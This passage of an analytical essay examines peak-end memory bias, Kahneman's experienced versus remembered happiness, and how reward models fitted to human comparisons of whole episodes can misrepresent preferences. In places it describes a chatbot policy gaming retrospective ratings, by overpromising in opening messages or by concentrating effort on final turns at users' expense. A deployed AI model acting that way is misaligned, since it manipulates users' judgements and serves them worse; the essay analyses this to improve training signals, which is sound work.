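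The overall evaluation predicted these intentions very well, and the ratings of recalled scenes added almost nothing. In a second experiment, with 91 students in the analysis, the researchers also asked about films centred on particular characters, and recalled scenes now mattered a good deal. The figures below are standardised weights from an equation that includes both kinds of memory.

| What the students might watch next | Overall evaluation | Recalled scenes |
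|---|---|---|
| The rest of the film, a sequel or something similar | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A film about the main character | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| A film about Lili, a funny and well-liked minor character | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| A film about Jamale, a less popular minor character | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Stragà and colleagues explain this by how informative each memory is for the decision. The overall verdict comes to mind quickly and is good enough for deciding whether to see a sequel, but it is little help in judging whether a film centered on Lili would work. The best predictor of choice may therefore depend on which choice the developer wants to predict. A closing score could predict well whether a user opens the chatbot again at all, but his memory of how it handled his last tax question may be more informative about whether he will bring it the next one.

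The film experiments also replicated the main spring-break finding. Adding a direct path from students' ratings of the film at the time to their intentions to see similar films did not significantly improve the predictions. In the first experiment, that path had a weight of 0.12 (p ≈ 0.11). Students who had enjoyed the film one standard deviation more gave an overall evaluation 0.61 higher a week later, and each additional unit of that evaluation went with an intention score 0.85 higher. Multiplying the two gives a substantial indirect effect through memory, about 0.52.

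This is weaker support than it looks, because many of the ratings "at the time" were retrospective. Half of the first group rated the film every four minutes, but the other half rated it once, just after it stopped, as did everyone in the second experiment. The researchers report that using the average of the repeated ratings did not change the first result. They still measured only people's intention to see the sequel, and they point out that the data are correlational, so wanting to see the sequel might itself improve someone's opinion of the film.

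The evidence that expectations affect memory is mixed. In the first experiment, expectations had a direct effect of 0.28 on the later overall evaluation, beyond their effect on enjoyment at the time. In the second, the direct effect was 0.08 and not statistically significant.

### Buses, couples and jobs

Memory does not always make an experience seem better than it was, which may make its bias harder for a developer to correct. For *The role of predicted, on-line experienced and remembered satisfaction in current choice*, Pedersen, Friman and Kristensson (2011) asked 62 car users to travel by public transport for a month. The car users remembered being less satisfied than they had said they were during the month. Pedersen and colleagues found that remembered satisfaction accounted for current use of public transport, but satisfaction during the trial did not.

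It isn't clear how much of this result comes from actual travel. Pedersen's thesis, *Affective Forecasting in Travel Mode Choice*, appears to report the same result and describes it as a finding about the "desire to repeat" the experience. The thesis also reports that car users felt more satisfied than they had predicted. So the students' expectations and memories were both high, while the car users' were both low. We would expect this pattern if memories drift back towards expectations, though other explanations are possible.

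Oishi and Sullivan's 2006 study of new dating couples looked at behaviour that is easier to verify, namely whether the couples were still together six months later. Its 158 participants rated their day and their satisfaction with life every evening for two weeks, according to the World Database of Happiness' entry *Oishi & Sullivan (2006)*. The database's *Correlational findings* show that, taken alone, daily happiness predicted staying together (a coefficient of 0.79), and so did remembered happiness (0.88). When the analysis also included satisfaction with one's own and one's partner's behaviour, and with the relationship as a whole, the coefficient was 1.3 for remembered happiness and a statistically non-significant −0.66 for daily happiness.

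Coefficients often diverge like this when an equation contains several measures that overlap heavily, so the negative number is not good evidence that happy days break couples up. The result does favour memory, and it concerns actual breakups. But an evening report is already a small retrospective judgement, and a couple can split up because of the other partner. Together with the colonoscopy trial, where none of the ratings during the procedure predicted who returned, this is the best evidence here that memory is the better predictor of what people do as well as what they say they want.

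Momentary ratings might predict better if researchers summarised them differently. Wirtz and colleagues gave every report equal weight, although earlier work had suggested that people don't. *Kahneman meets the Quitters* (Clark and Georgellis, 2006) compared how well several summaries of yearly job-satisfaction scores predicted whether people quit their jobs. The scores came from large British and German surveys covering more than 22,000 spells of employment, about 3,600 of which ended in a quit.

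Suppose a worker's scores over five years are 5, 4, 6, 3 and 5. The average of all five is 4.6, the average of the best and latest is 5.5, and the average of the worst and latest is 4. The best-and-latest average was the strongest predictor of quitting in Britain, and the worst-and-latest average was the strongest in Germany. Both predicted quitting better than the plain average or the latest score alone.

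Clark and Georgellis were choosing among six formulas, and the best one differed between the countries, which is a reason for caution. In some groups, such as British workers over 35, the single most extreme score did best. The data give good support to the idea that extreme years count for more than ordinary ones, but less support to any exact formula. Yearly satisfaction scores are also very different from ratings given whenever a handheld computer beeps, and the surveys contain no retrospective rating of the whole job to compare with these summaries.

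If averaged turn ratings predict return visits poorly, the developer can try combining the peak rating with the last one before giving up on the ratings. This might improve her forecasts, but training on that combination would give the policy the same incentives as training on peak-end judgements.

### Using these results to pick a signal

If the developer wants a signal that predicts people's choices, she should start with remembered ratings. The evidence for this is reasonable, though mostly indirect, so she should then check the ratings against what her own users do. If she asks users in the same survey to rate the remembered experience and say whether they intend to return, the two answers may agree for reasons that have little to do with later behaviour.

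A remembered rating can also reward the policy for raising expectations. In the first film experiment, a student whose expectations were one standard deviation higher enjoyed the film more at the time, and that enjoyment accounts for about 0.37 of the rise in her later evaluation (0.61 × 0.61). Under the welfare-tracking criterion, this part is a real gain, because she had a better time. The direct effect of 0.28 raised her later evaluation without any matching improvement in her reported experience. The policy can't control what users expect before they open a chatbot, but it does control its opening messages. If the effect is real, the policy could earn a higher remembered rating by promising an excellent answer and then giving an ordinary one, at least with users who don't notice the difference.

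Wirtz and colleagues infer that if remembered ratings are less accurate and yet guide choice, people probably often choose things that "fail to optimize hedonic experience". They don't treat success at predicting choice as proof that memory is the better measure of experience.

Memory can lead people to choose the wrong holiday when it improves some holidays more than others, as it might if people had expected more of those holidays. If everyone remembered every holiday as one point better than it was, the best holiday would still come out on top and nobody would choose badly. The spring-break study followed one trip per student, so it could not show anyone preferring the worse of two holidays. The public-transport study comes closer to showing a bad choice, because a car user who remembers the bus as worse than it was may go back to driving.

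Ariely and Loewenstein's point about the pleasures of anticipation and memory applies to holidays too. Mitchell, who led the research on the cyclists, and his team suggest in an article from the Association for Psychological Science that people may travel partly for these pleasures, because they last longer than the trip. So a student who loves remembering a mediocre week may not be making a mistake if she wants to repeat it. But people seem to overestimate the pleasure they will get from memories. *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) reports that they look back on their experiences less than they expect, mainly because the experiences stop coming to mind. Remembering a trip adds to someone's welfare only while she is doing it, and neither her rating of the trip nor her wish to repeat it measures how much time she spends remembering it.

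## Kahneman's proposal to measure happiness moment by moment

If people choose by memory and memory is sometimes wrong, neither their choices nor their recollections will reliably show how well their time went. Kahneman concluded in the 1990s that researchers would have to measure experience as it happened and add up the measurements themselves. The economist Francis Edgeworth had imagined a similar method in 1881, using a machine that would plot a person's pleasure as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's total happiness over any period.

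Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, proposed a version without the machine. He defined a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of a dense record of their momentary ratings. "Objective" describes only the rule for combining the ratings, since each rating is the person's own report. Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz, in the *Preface* to the same book, wanted nations to start collecting such records from samples of people, alongside their existing social indicators.

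### Why economists had given up on pleasure

Nineteenth-century economists still worked with experienced utility, as Bentham had. Their successors replaced it with decision utility because they thought they could not observe other people's pleasure and did not need to, since a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose them.

In reply to the claim about observation, Kahneman and colleagues point out that the loudness of a noise is as private as pain, yet psychologists have measured it for decades. Reports of pain from electric shocks, or of pleasure from sugar solutions, vary with the strength of the stimulus in an orderly way that is similar across people. Facial expressions and other bodily signs agree imperfectly with these reports.

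The claim about choice fails for the amnesiac with two toasters. People with normal memories have a milder version of his problem, and they are also bad at predicting what they will enjoy. In two experiments described by Kahneman and colleagues, people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yoghurt or music would change over a week of repeated consumption. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) attribute such errors partly to people underestimating how much they will get used to new circumstances, and partly to a "focusing illusion", in which people overestimate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

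Natural selection can leave us with inaccurate memories of our own pleasure because it favours fitness, and a creature can be fit without maximising its pleasure over time. Rats that have received repeated shocks show more fear if the shocks were stronger, but not if they lasted longer. Remembering how bad a place was may be enough to keep a rat away from it.

### When moments can be added

Kahneman and colleagues don't simply assume that happiness is a sum. They start from conditions that seem hard to reject and prove that the sum follows. Let $u(t)$ be a person's rating at time $t$, on a scale where 0 means neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The main theorem needs three conditions (plus some technical ones):

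1. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Raising the rating of any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Total utility then ranks episodes of length $T$ by

$$\int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt, \qquad v(0)=0,$$

where $v$ is a function that never decreases as the rating rises.

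The function $v$ is needed because a rating of −6 may not be twice as bad as a rating of −3. Suppose someone who knows the scale judges that one minute at −5 is exactly as bad as two minutes at −3. Adding the raw ratings would make the two minutes worse, at −6 compared with −5. To match the person's judgement, $v$ must count a minute at −5 as twice as bad as a minute at −3. If the differences between ratings are already meaningful, a fourth condition makes $v$ unnecessary, and researchers can add the ratings directly.

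The third condition is the most demanding because it makes sense only if each rating reflects everything that matters about its moment, including the effects of what came before and what the person expects to come next. If each rating does, the order of the ratings doesn't affect the total.

The claim that order doesn't matter sounds plainly false at first, because a strenuous game of tennis is much less enjoyable just after a rich lunch. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises the same objection with the example of John, who plays football and drinks a beer. If John plays first, he rates the game 6 and the beer 7, a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the game −3, a total of 2.

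But in this example the order of *events* changed the ratings, and the totals correctly reflect that. The condition requires only that a 6 followed by a 7 be worth as much as a 7 followed by a 6. Mitrouchev suggests limiting the condition to episodes far enough apart in time not to affect each other. That restriction would make sense if researchers were adding up fixed values for football and beer, but they are adding up how John felt, so they don't need it.

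A whole life is a harder case. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis imagine a 60-year-old woman who was much happier in her thirties than in her forties, or the reverse. They see no compelling reason to care which decade was the happier one. Many people would care, and I suspect one reason is that they prefer a life that gets better.

 Anyone who holds that view on reflection is rejecting the condition itself, and more careful ratings won't change her mind.

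The theory also gives every moment equal weight, whenever it occurs. Kahneman and Riis say that graduation day may matter more than other days because looking forward to it and remembering it make other moments better. Economists usually allow people to discount the future. Kahneman and colleagues reply that discounting reflects the position of someone deciding now, whereas the total is not calculated from the standpoint of any particular date. They add that discounting favours self-destructive habits that bring pleasure early and harm late.

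### Why the scale needs a true zero

If one episode has six moments rated 6 and another has twelve moments rated 4, their ratings sum to 36 and 48, which ranks the longer episode higher. If 5 is the neutral rating, each moment counts by its distance from 5, so the totals become +6 and −12 and the ranking reverses. The longer episode was mildly unpleasant throughout, and its original sum was higher only because it had more moments.

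If the neutral rating is $c$, the totals are $36-6c$ and $48-12c$, which are equal when $c=2$. The shorter episode is better if $c$ is above 2 and the longer one if it is below 2, so we can't tell which episode is better without knowing which rating is neutral.

Averaging avoids the problem when the periods compared are equally long, such as two whole days, because 6 is higher than 4 wherever the zero is. But an average can't show whether to prolong an episode. With neutral at 5, adding a slightly pleasant moment rated 5.5 to six moments rated 6 raises the total, measured from neutral, from 6 to 6.5, yet lowers the average from 6 to about 5.9.

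Kahneman and colleagues compare the neutral state to a neutral temperature. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Different stimuli can therefore produce the same neutral experience.

Mitrouchev doubts that this stability lasts outside a short experiment. His example is a woman who becomes rich enough to afford caviar and then rates tuna lower than she used to. If she enjoys the tuna less, her lower rating is accurate. But she might enjoy it as much as before and have become stricter about what deserves a 7, in which case the rating is misleading. We can't tell which has happened from her ratings alone.

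It is also hard to rate a headache, a pang of guilt and a piece of music with one number, especially when they occur together. Kahneman and Riis concede that people may not be able to do this by introspection without training. They suggest asking people whether they are impatient for the present situation to end or want it to continue, because people and other animals constantly have to resolve conflicting feelings in order to act. But the answer depends partly on what comes next. A person enjoying a party may want it to end because a better one is starting.

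### Collecting the record

In experience sampling, a device prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing and how they feel, as handheld computers did in the spring-break study. This avoids most errors of memory, but Kahneman and Riis call it impractical for comparing whole populations because it burdens participants and makes them hard to recruit and retain. Smartphones have since made the equipment easier to provide, but the prompts still interrupt whatever the person is doing. A handful of prompts a day can also miss a short, intense moment.

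Kahneman and colleagues say several studies found that reporting had little or no effect on people's later judgments, though Ariely's experiment with the vice found an effect.

The day reconstruction method requires less effort from participants. They first write a short diary of the previous day, divided into episodes. For each episode, they report when it began and ended, what they were doing, where they were, whom they were with, and how strongly they felt various emotions on a scale from 0 to 6. Researchers can weight the ratings by the length of each episode. The diary is meant to bring back specific memories, which yield more accurate reports than asking people how they generally feel.

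When 1,018 working women in Texas completed the questionnaire, the distribution of their moods and the pattern of those moods over the day resembled earlier results from experience sampling. This supports the group averages, but it doesn't show that each woman remembered her own day correctly. A woman who gave a single rating to a two-hour meeting, for example, could well have given too much weight to how it ended.

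On the 0–6 scale, the women's enjoyment averaged 4.68 when socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when interacting with their boss and doing nothing else. If those averages held for an extra hour, moving an hour from commuting alone to socialising with friends would raise average enjoyment over a 16-hour waking day by about 0.11 points. Kahneman and Riis regard changing how people spend their time as one of the more practical ways to improve people's lives.

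Income had a correlation of 0.20 with the women's satisfaction with life, but only 0.05 with their average enjoyment of the day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women, yet reported slightly better moods. The correlation between the women's life satisfaction and their feelings during the day was 0.38. The true correlation is probably higher, because one day is a small sample of a life. But the results for income and divorce suggest that noise alone doesn't explain the gap between the two measures.

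Kahneman and Riis also wanted to check people's reports against electrical activity in the front of the brain, which researchers had linked to positive and negative feeling, when comparing countries. The French report much lower life satisfaction than Americans, and the gap is about as large as the one between employed and unemployed Americans. The French also describe themselves as less healthy, although they live three years longer. They may just judge their lives more harshly, and a physiological measure might help show whether they also feel worse.

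### Objections to the sum

Many people want things that a record of their pleasure would leave out, such as raising children well or finishing difficult work, even if these make most days less pleasant. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experience they wanted. He argued that we would have reason not to plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

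Kahneman never claimed that only pleasure matters. In their 1999 preface, he, Diener and Schwarz wrote that the balance of pleasure and pain does not settle the quality of a life. Kahneman and Riis add that any view of the good life has to treat some states as better than others, so how time is spent still matters to someone who values absorption in a task more than pleasure. This is true, but it does not answer Nozick's point, because a person in the machine could feel absorbed all day without accomplishing anything. She could also look back on her life with great satisfaction, so Nozick's argument counts against remembered happiness as well.

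Another objection is that people go on enjoying their memories for years. In a passage that Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman and Sugden describe a life as a stock of good and bad memories, more like a photograph album than a home movie. The plan that gives someone the most pleasure over time may not leave her with the best memories.

The theory can count the pleasure of looking through the album. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of an extended outcome that includes both a safari in Kenya and the later occasions for showing slides and telling stories about it. But nobody can keep recording a person's experience for decades, and Mitrouchev, crediting Wakker, notes that such an inclusive measure would be hard to use. The sum also leaves out any value the album has beyond the pleasure of looking at it, however long the recording continues.

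Another objection is that the proposal invites paternalism, because officials may feel entitled to choose for someone if researchers can show that her own choices don't maximise her pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues say they do not mean to support this. Their findings weaken one popular argument against interference, that people generally know what is good for them. They think the better arguments are the value of freedom and the danger that those with coercive power will abuse it, and neither depends on people choosing well. So someone can accept the momentary record as a measure of experience without accepting that anyone should use it to overrule people's choices.

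### Which happiness people say they want

In *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, Mogilner and Norton (2018) asked 3,351 people in five studies to choose between happiness they would feel from moment to moment and happiness they would feel when looking back. In the first study, which recruited 1,145 Americans online, some chose for their next hour and others for the day, the year or their whole life.

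Of the participants, 79% chose experienced happiness for their lives, but only 49% chose it for the next hour and 48% for the day. Those who preferred experienced happiness most often said that one should live in the present. Those who preferred remembered happiness mostly wanted something that lasted or said they treasured their memories, and few mentioned achievement.

The difference might have come from impatience, since people who choose remembered happiness for a whole life must wait a long time for it. To test this, Mogilner and Norton asked some people to choose for an hour in the last year of their lives. Again about half, 54%, chose experienced happiness, compared with 78% of those choosing for their whole lives. The length of the period seems to matter more than the wait. The pattern stayed much the same whether remembered happiness meant feeling happy on looking back, thinking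 of the time as happy or remembering it as happy.

In another study, students about to leave for a week's spring break saw the week marked on a calendar. When the calendar showed a single month, where the week looked long, 77% wanted a break they would experience as happy, compared with 60% when it showed the whole year.

The last study went beyond the United States:

| | Chose experienced happiness for their life | Chose it for the next hour |
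|---|---|---|
| England and the Netherlands | 65% | 38% |
| China and Japan | 81% | 84% |

Mogilner and Norton attribute the difference to a Puritan work ethic in the West and Buddhist teaching in the East. The data can't confirm that explanation, but they show that the preference for experienced happiness over a lifetime is not limited to Americans.

These answers came from an abstract question with only two options, and nobody had to give anything up. They may reflect what people think a wise person would say. Still, they are a problem for anyone who defends remembered happiness on the ground that people want it. Mogilner and Norton also warn that if Westerners plan their lives an hour at a time, they may end up with a different kind of happiness from the one they favour overall.

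### Kahneman's change of view

In the 1990s, Kahneman treated people's judgments of their lives as flawed measures of objective happiness. By 2005 he had dropped that position. He and Riis wrote that evaluation and memory matter in their own right, because they influence decisions and because people care deeply about the story of their lives. They wanted researchers to measure experience and evaluation separately, and they left open what well-being is when the two differ.

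Kahneman went further in a 2018 interview with the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, which Mitrouchev quotes. "I gradually became convinced that people don't want to be happy", he said, using "happy" to describe what someone feels here and now. He believed they want to be satisfied with their lives. He thought he had developed tools for promoting something important that most people weren't interested in.

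Mitrouchev takes this to support using remembered utility as the standard of welfare, but Kahneman's later account was less definite. In 2022 he said that he had given up on happiness as *the* solution but had not adopted life evaluation in its place. He was troubled that his theory of well-being didn't match what people wanted for themselves. He could not see how to resolve this, and moved on to other work.

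Kahneman's evidence about what people want was largely indirect. Life satisfaction depends heavily on conventional success, which many people also aim for in their long-term plans. Mogilner and Norton's participants said nearly the opposite when asked about their lives as a whole. The two findings may be compatible, because remembering a time as happy is different from being satisfied with one's achievements, and the experiments did not offer satisfaction as an option. People may also pursue success while believing they ought to enjoy the present.

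Whichever is right, Kahneman's doubts don't justify the students' choice of the longer cold-water trial. The students accepted extra pain because of a misleading memory, which is different from accepting years of hard work for a life to be proud of.

### The case for deferring to choice

Researchers can judge a measure by how well it predicts choices without agreeing on a neutral point or having a way to compare guilt with a headache. They can check its predictions against what people do next. But if two researchers disagree about how many minutes of mild pain equal one minute of severe pain, later events may never show which of them is right.

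Relying on people's choices also lets them decide how much each part of their lives matters. They can count meaning, duty and their family's interests without translating them into pleasure. They may even have a good reason to prefer more pain. Mitrouchev cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who mentions people who accept suffering as penance or to make themselves tougher. An observer who had only a record of their pain would call their choices mistakes.

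Mitrouchev also argues that, outside a few experiments, researchers have rarely shown that people's choices diverge from their experienced welfare. To call a choice a mistake, researchers need to know what the person would have done with an accurate memory or forecast, and they usually don't. He cites a 2017 study by Akay and colleagues, which compared British households' choices with their reported well-being and found that the two largely agreed. Kahneman and colleagues themselves expected the assumption that people maximise utility to be a good approximation in many situations and to fail badly in others.

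Research like the British comparison usually asks people to judge their lives overall. If this one did too, it is weaker evidence than it appears. Kahneman's account of memory predicts that people's choices will agree with such judgments, and that agreement is little evidence of how their days felt.

Another difficulty is deciding which choices deserve deference. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people saw written profiles of a short and a long painful episode side by side. Almost all of them chose the short one, although most people who judge such profiles one at a time rate the long one as less bad. Someone who wants the person to be the judge would presumably respect the choice made with both profiles in view. But people seldom see their past experiences side by side, so a measure that predicts their everyday choices will mostly predict choices made without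 that comparison.

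## Reward models trained on comparisons of whole episodes

Developers who train simulated robots and game-playing programs from human feedback usually ask people to compare two pieces of behaviour instead of scoring one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for tasks as complex as Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and said which showed better behaviour. They could also call a pair equal or impossible to compare, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for a good one.

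Each clip is a series of steps, and the reward model gives every step a number $r$. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of these numbers over the two clips. The method assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2).$$

If the sums are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of one point raises it to 0.73, and a lead of three points to 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts $r$ to make the answers people gave as probable as possible, and a second stage trains the policy to maximize the sum.

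The formula therefore assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards of its steps. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, say that this assumption survives because it is simple and mathematically convenient, not because anyone has good evidence for it. *SP3O* (2026) still uses it, turning each preference into an estimate of the difference between two summed rewards, although it has no separate reward model.

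A clip of one or two seconds leaves little for memory to distort, but the assumption becomes much riskier when people compare whole episodes.

### What a summed model makes of 2-5-8-4

In the experiment with discomfort ratings on paper, people judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less bad than 2-5-8. Suppose a developer fits a summed reward model to judgements like this one, and let $r(d)$ be the reward for a moment of discomfort $d$. To predict that most people prefer the longer series, the model needs

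$$r(2)+r(5)+r(8)+r(4) > r(2)+r(5)+r(8), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(4) > 0.$$

The first three terms cancel, which leaves a positive reward for a moment of pain. If 80% of people preferred the longer series, the best-fitting reward for that moment would be $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. A policy trained on this model would gain 1.39 points for each moment of discomfort 4 it added, or about 28 points for twenty.

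The people who made the judgements never endorsed that. If they judge by peak and end, the first milder moment improves their memory of the episode and nineteen more add nothing. They liked the way the episode ended, but a model that sums reward over moments can represent this only by giving discomfort 4 a positive reward wherever it occurs.

Researchers can block this derivation by comparing only clips of equal length, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) do in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The shorter series then needs a fourth moment. If that moment has no discomfort, the choice is between 2-5-8-0 and 2-5-8-4, and a person who judges by peak and end will sensibly pick the first.

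Equal lengths don't remove the conflict altogether, though. Take the series 4-4-8 and 8-8-4. The second contains more discomfort (20 against 16), but its peak and end average 6, while those of the first average 8. Someone who judges by peak and end prefers the second, and the summed model then needs

$$2r(8)+r(4) > 2r(4)+r(8), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(8) > r(4).$$

The model now has to assign more reward to severe discomfort than to mild discomfort. Real data would also include many comparisons that imply the opposite, such as 4-4-4 against 8-8-8, so the fitted values would be a compromise. A developer could look for this effect by checking whether the model's wrong predictions cluster in pairs where the worse episode ended better.

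### Judging where a clip is heading

A summed model can also fail for reasons unrelated to faulty memory. Suppose a robot loses one point for each step it takes, and a person compares a clip of three steps towards the exit with one of three steps away from it. Both sums are −3, so the model predicts that the person is equally likely to prefer either clip, although the robot is clearly doing better in the first.

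Knox, in *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, proposes that people judge decisions instead. In his model, the regret of a step is how much choosing it lowers the best result the robot can still achieve. A step towards the exit has no regret, and a step away from it has some. In 1,812 human comparisons from a simulated delivery task, regret predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also produced better policies.

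People also consider what they think the robot can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The short road is better if the car will drive perfectly after training, but if it won't, a person who preferred that road has helped teach it something dangerous. In their human study, priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which clips they preferred.

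This makes the peak-end rule harder to detect in comparison data. A reward model that gives great weight to the last step of a clip may have learned a memory bias, but the last frame also shows where the robot is about to go, which people can reasonably care about. In the cold-water experiment, nothing came after the last moment, so people had no such reason to give it extra weight. Before treating people's emphasis on the ending as a bias, the developer should check whether the episode had really finished when they judged it.

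### Models that let moments interact

Several groups have dropped the assumption that each step counts by itself. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, partly because of Kahneman's findings about memorable moments, replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t .$$

The value $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to that step, and the weight $w_t$ on the whole clip. A neural network learns both from people's comparisons. Kim and colleagues then trained policies on the learned rewards and scored the policies with the reward functions that the tasks' designers had written.

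| Tasks | Trained on the designers' reward | Trained on preferences, each step by itself | Trained on preferences, Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

The comparisons came from real people, so this is good evidence that letting steps interact helps recover what they wanted. It doesn't show that they followed the peak-end rule, because they may have been looking ahead, as Knox suggests, or noticing things missing from the robot's recorded state.

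The weighted model can match people's judgement that 2-5-8-4 is less bad than 2-5-8 without rewarding the extra pain. In Kim and colleagues' network the weights add up to one, so an episode's score is a weighted average of its moments' values. If each moment's value is minus its discomfort, and the worst and last moments each get half the weight, the score is −8 for 2-5-8 and −6 for 2-5-8-4. Kim and colleagues train the policy on the values without the weights, so a policy trained this way would lose four points for each extra moment of discomfort 4. In principle, then, a developer could collect retrospective judgements and still train a policy that does well by the welfare-tracking criterion.

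I would not count on the weights to capture only errors of memory and the values to capture only the quality of experience, because nothing in the fitting procedure enforces that split. Since the weights add up to one, adding 10 to every value raises every clip's score by 10 and doesn't change the predictions. A discomfort of 4 could therefore have a value of +6 just as well as −4. The values may also depend on earlier steps, so training could build people's liking for a good ending into them.

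Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, start from one overall label per episode. "Non-Markovian" means that the reward for a step may depend on what came before it. In multiple instance learning, a program sees a label for a whole bag of items and has to work out what each item contributed. Here the bag is the episode, and the reward for each step depends on a hidden state $h$ that the model updates as the episode goes on:

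$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and action at step $t$, and $G$ is the overall label. To reproduce peak-end judgements, $h$ only has to store the worst moment so far and the latest one. In the episode 2-5-8-4, the remembered discomfort after each step is 2, 5, 8 and 6, so the step rewards are −2, −3, −3 and +2. Another moment of discomfort 4 would earn nothing, because the remembered discomfort would stay at 6. This model reproduces the judgement faithfully, so a policy trained on it would add one milder ending and then stop, whereas the policy trained on the plain sum would keep adding pain.

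Early and colleagues tested their models on five simulated tasks. In one, an agent earns points for standing in a treasure zone only if it has already picked up a key, but the recorded state contains only its position. A model that treated each step separately predicted the episode labels with a mean squared error of 7.8, and their most reliable model reduced the error to 0.4. Because all the labels were generated by computer, the experiments show that such models can learn hidden dependencies, but not how well they would capture a person's memory.

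Early and colleagues suggest, among other uses, a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. It might learn that customers judge by peaks and endings, and arrange the schedule and budget around a few key moments. In a footnote, they ask whether such an agent should maximise the ratings with or without this peak-end bias, and they leave the answer to others. The agent would keep the bias under the choice-predictive criterion and remove it under the welfare-tracking one. Early and colleagues insist that the reward model should include the bias in either case. The 2-5-8-4 example supports this, because a model that could not represent the bias necessarily got the value of pain wrong.

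*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for testing methods of this kind, includes a simulated "myopic" teacher that gives more weight to the end of a clip. In a clip of $H$ steps, this teacher multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^{H-t}$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the discomfort of 2-5-8 totals 11 and that of 2-5-8-4 totals 9.5, so the teacher prefers the longer series. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are about 14.1 and 16.7, so it prefers the shorter one. The myopic teacher captures only the "end" in the peak-end rule, because it discounts an intense moment early in a long clip as heavily as any other moment at that point.

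### Twelve units of effort

A reward model that predicts retrospective judgements more accurately can train a policy more precisely towards whatever those judgements overweight. For example, a policy might have 12 units of effort to spread over six turns of a conversation. A turn that receives $e$ units has quality $2\sqrt{e}$, so each extra unit spent on a turn adds less quality than the one before.

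| How the policy spends its effort | Quality of the six turns | Sum | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units on every turn | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 | 17.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 unit on each of the first five, 7 on the last | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 5.3 | 15.3 | 5.3 |
| 6 units on the third turn, 6 on the last | 0, 0, 4.9, 0, 0, 4.9 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| All 12 units on the last turn | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

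Spreading the effort evenly across turns gives the highest sum. Putting all of it into the last turn gives the highest peak-end score, higher than splitting it between a peak and an ending, because the last turn then counts as both.

The last row is an extreme case, since no sensible user would sit through five worthless turns. The second row may be more realistic. If something other than the training signal, such as the user's ability to leave, keeps every turn at a quality of at least 2, the best policy for peak-end judgements still achieves 90% of the highest possible sum. The harm from a retrospective signal therefore depends considerably on what keeps the quality of ordinary turns from falling.

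A developer who trains on the sum gets an evenly helpful chatbot, which has the lowest peak-end score of the four in the table. If users choose by memory, they will prefer a competitor's chatbot that serves them less well for most of the conversation.

### When the sum prolongs and the average cuts short

The welfare-tracking approach also has problems, the first of which is that comparisons of equal-length clips cannot show where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding two points to every step raises the totals of two three-step clips by six each, so the difference between them doesn't change. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero by convention.

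The choice of zero point for the reward can change the best policy when the policy controls the length of the episode. If a robot loses a point for each step until it reaches the exit, the best policy is to leave at once. If every step is then worth two points more, the best policy is never to leave. Both versions fit people's answers equally well. Knox warns that shifts like this can change the best policy catastrophically. His partial remedy is to include clips that run past the end of an episode, where every step has a reward of zero, so that the data contain a fixed zero. This improved results in 30 small simulated tasks. Bewley and Lecue avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length, which is impossible with conversations. For instance, they changed a moon-landing game so that it continues after the craft has landed.

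Suppose the developer does know the neutral point, and a user would rate successive turns +4, +3, +2, +1 and +1 relative to it.

| The policy stops after turn | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

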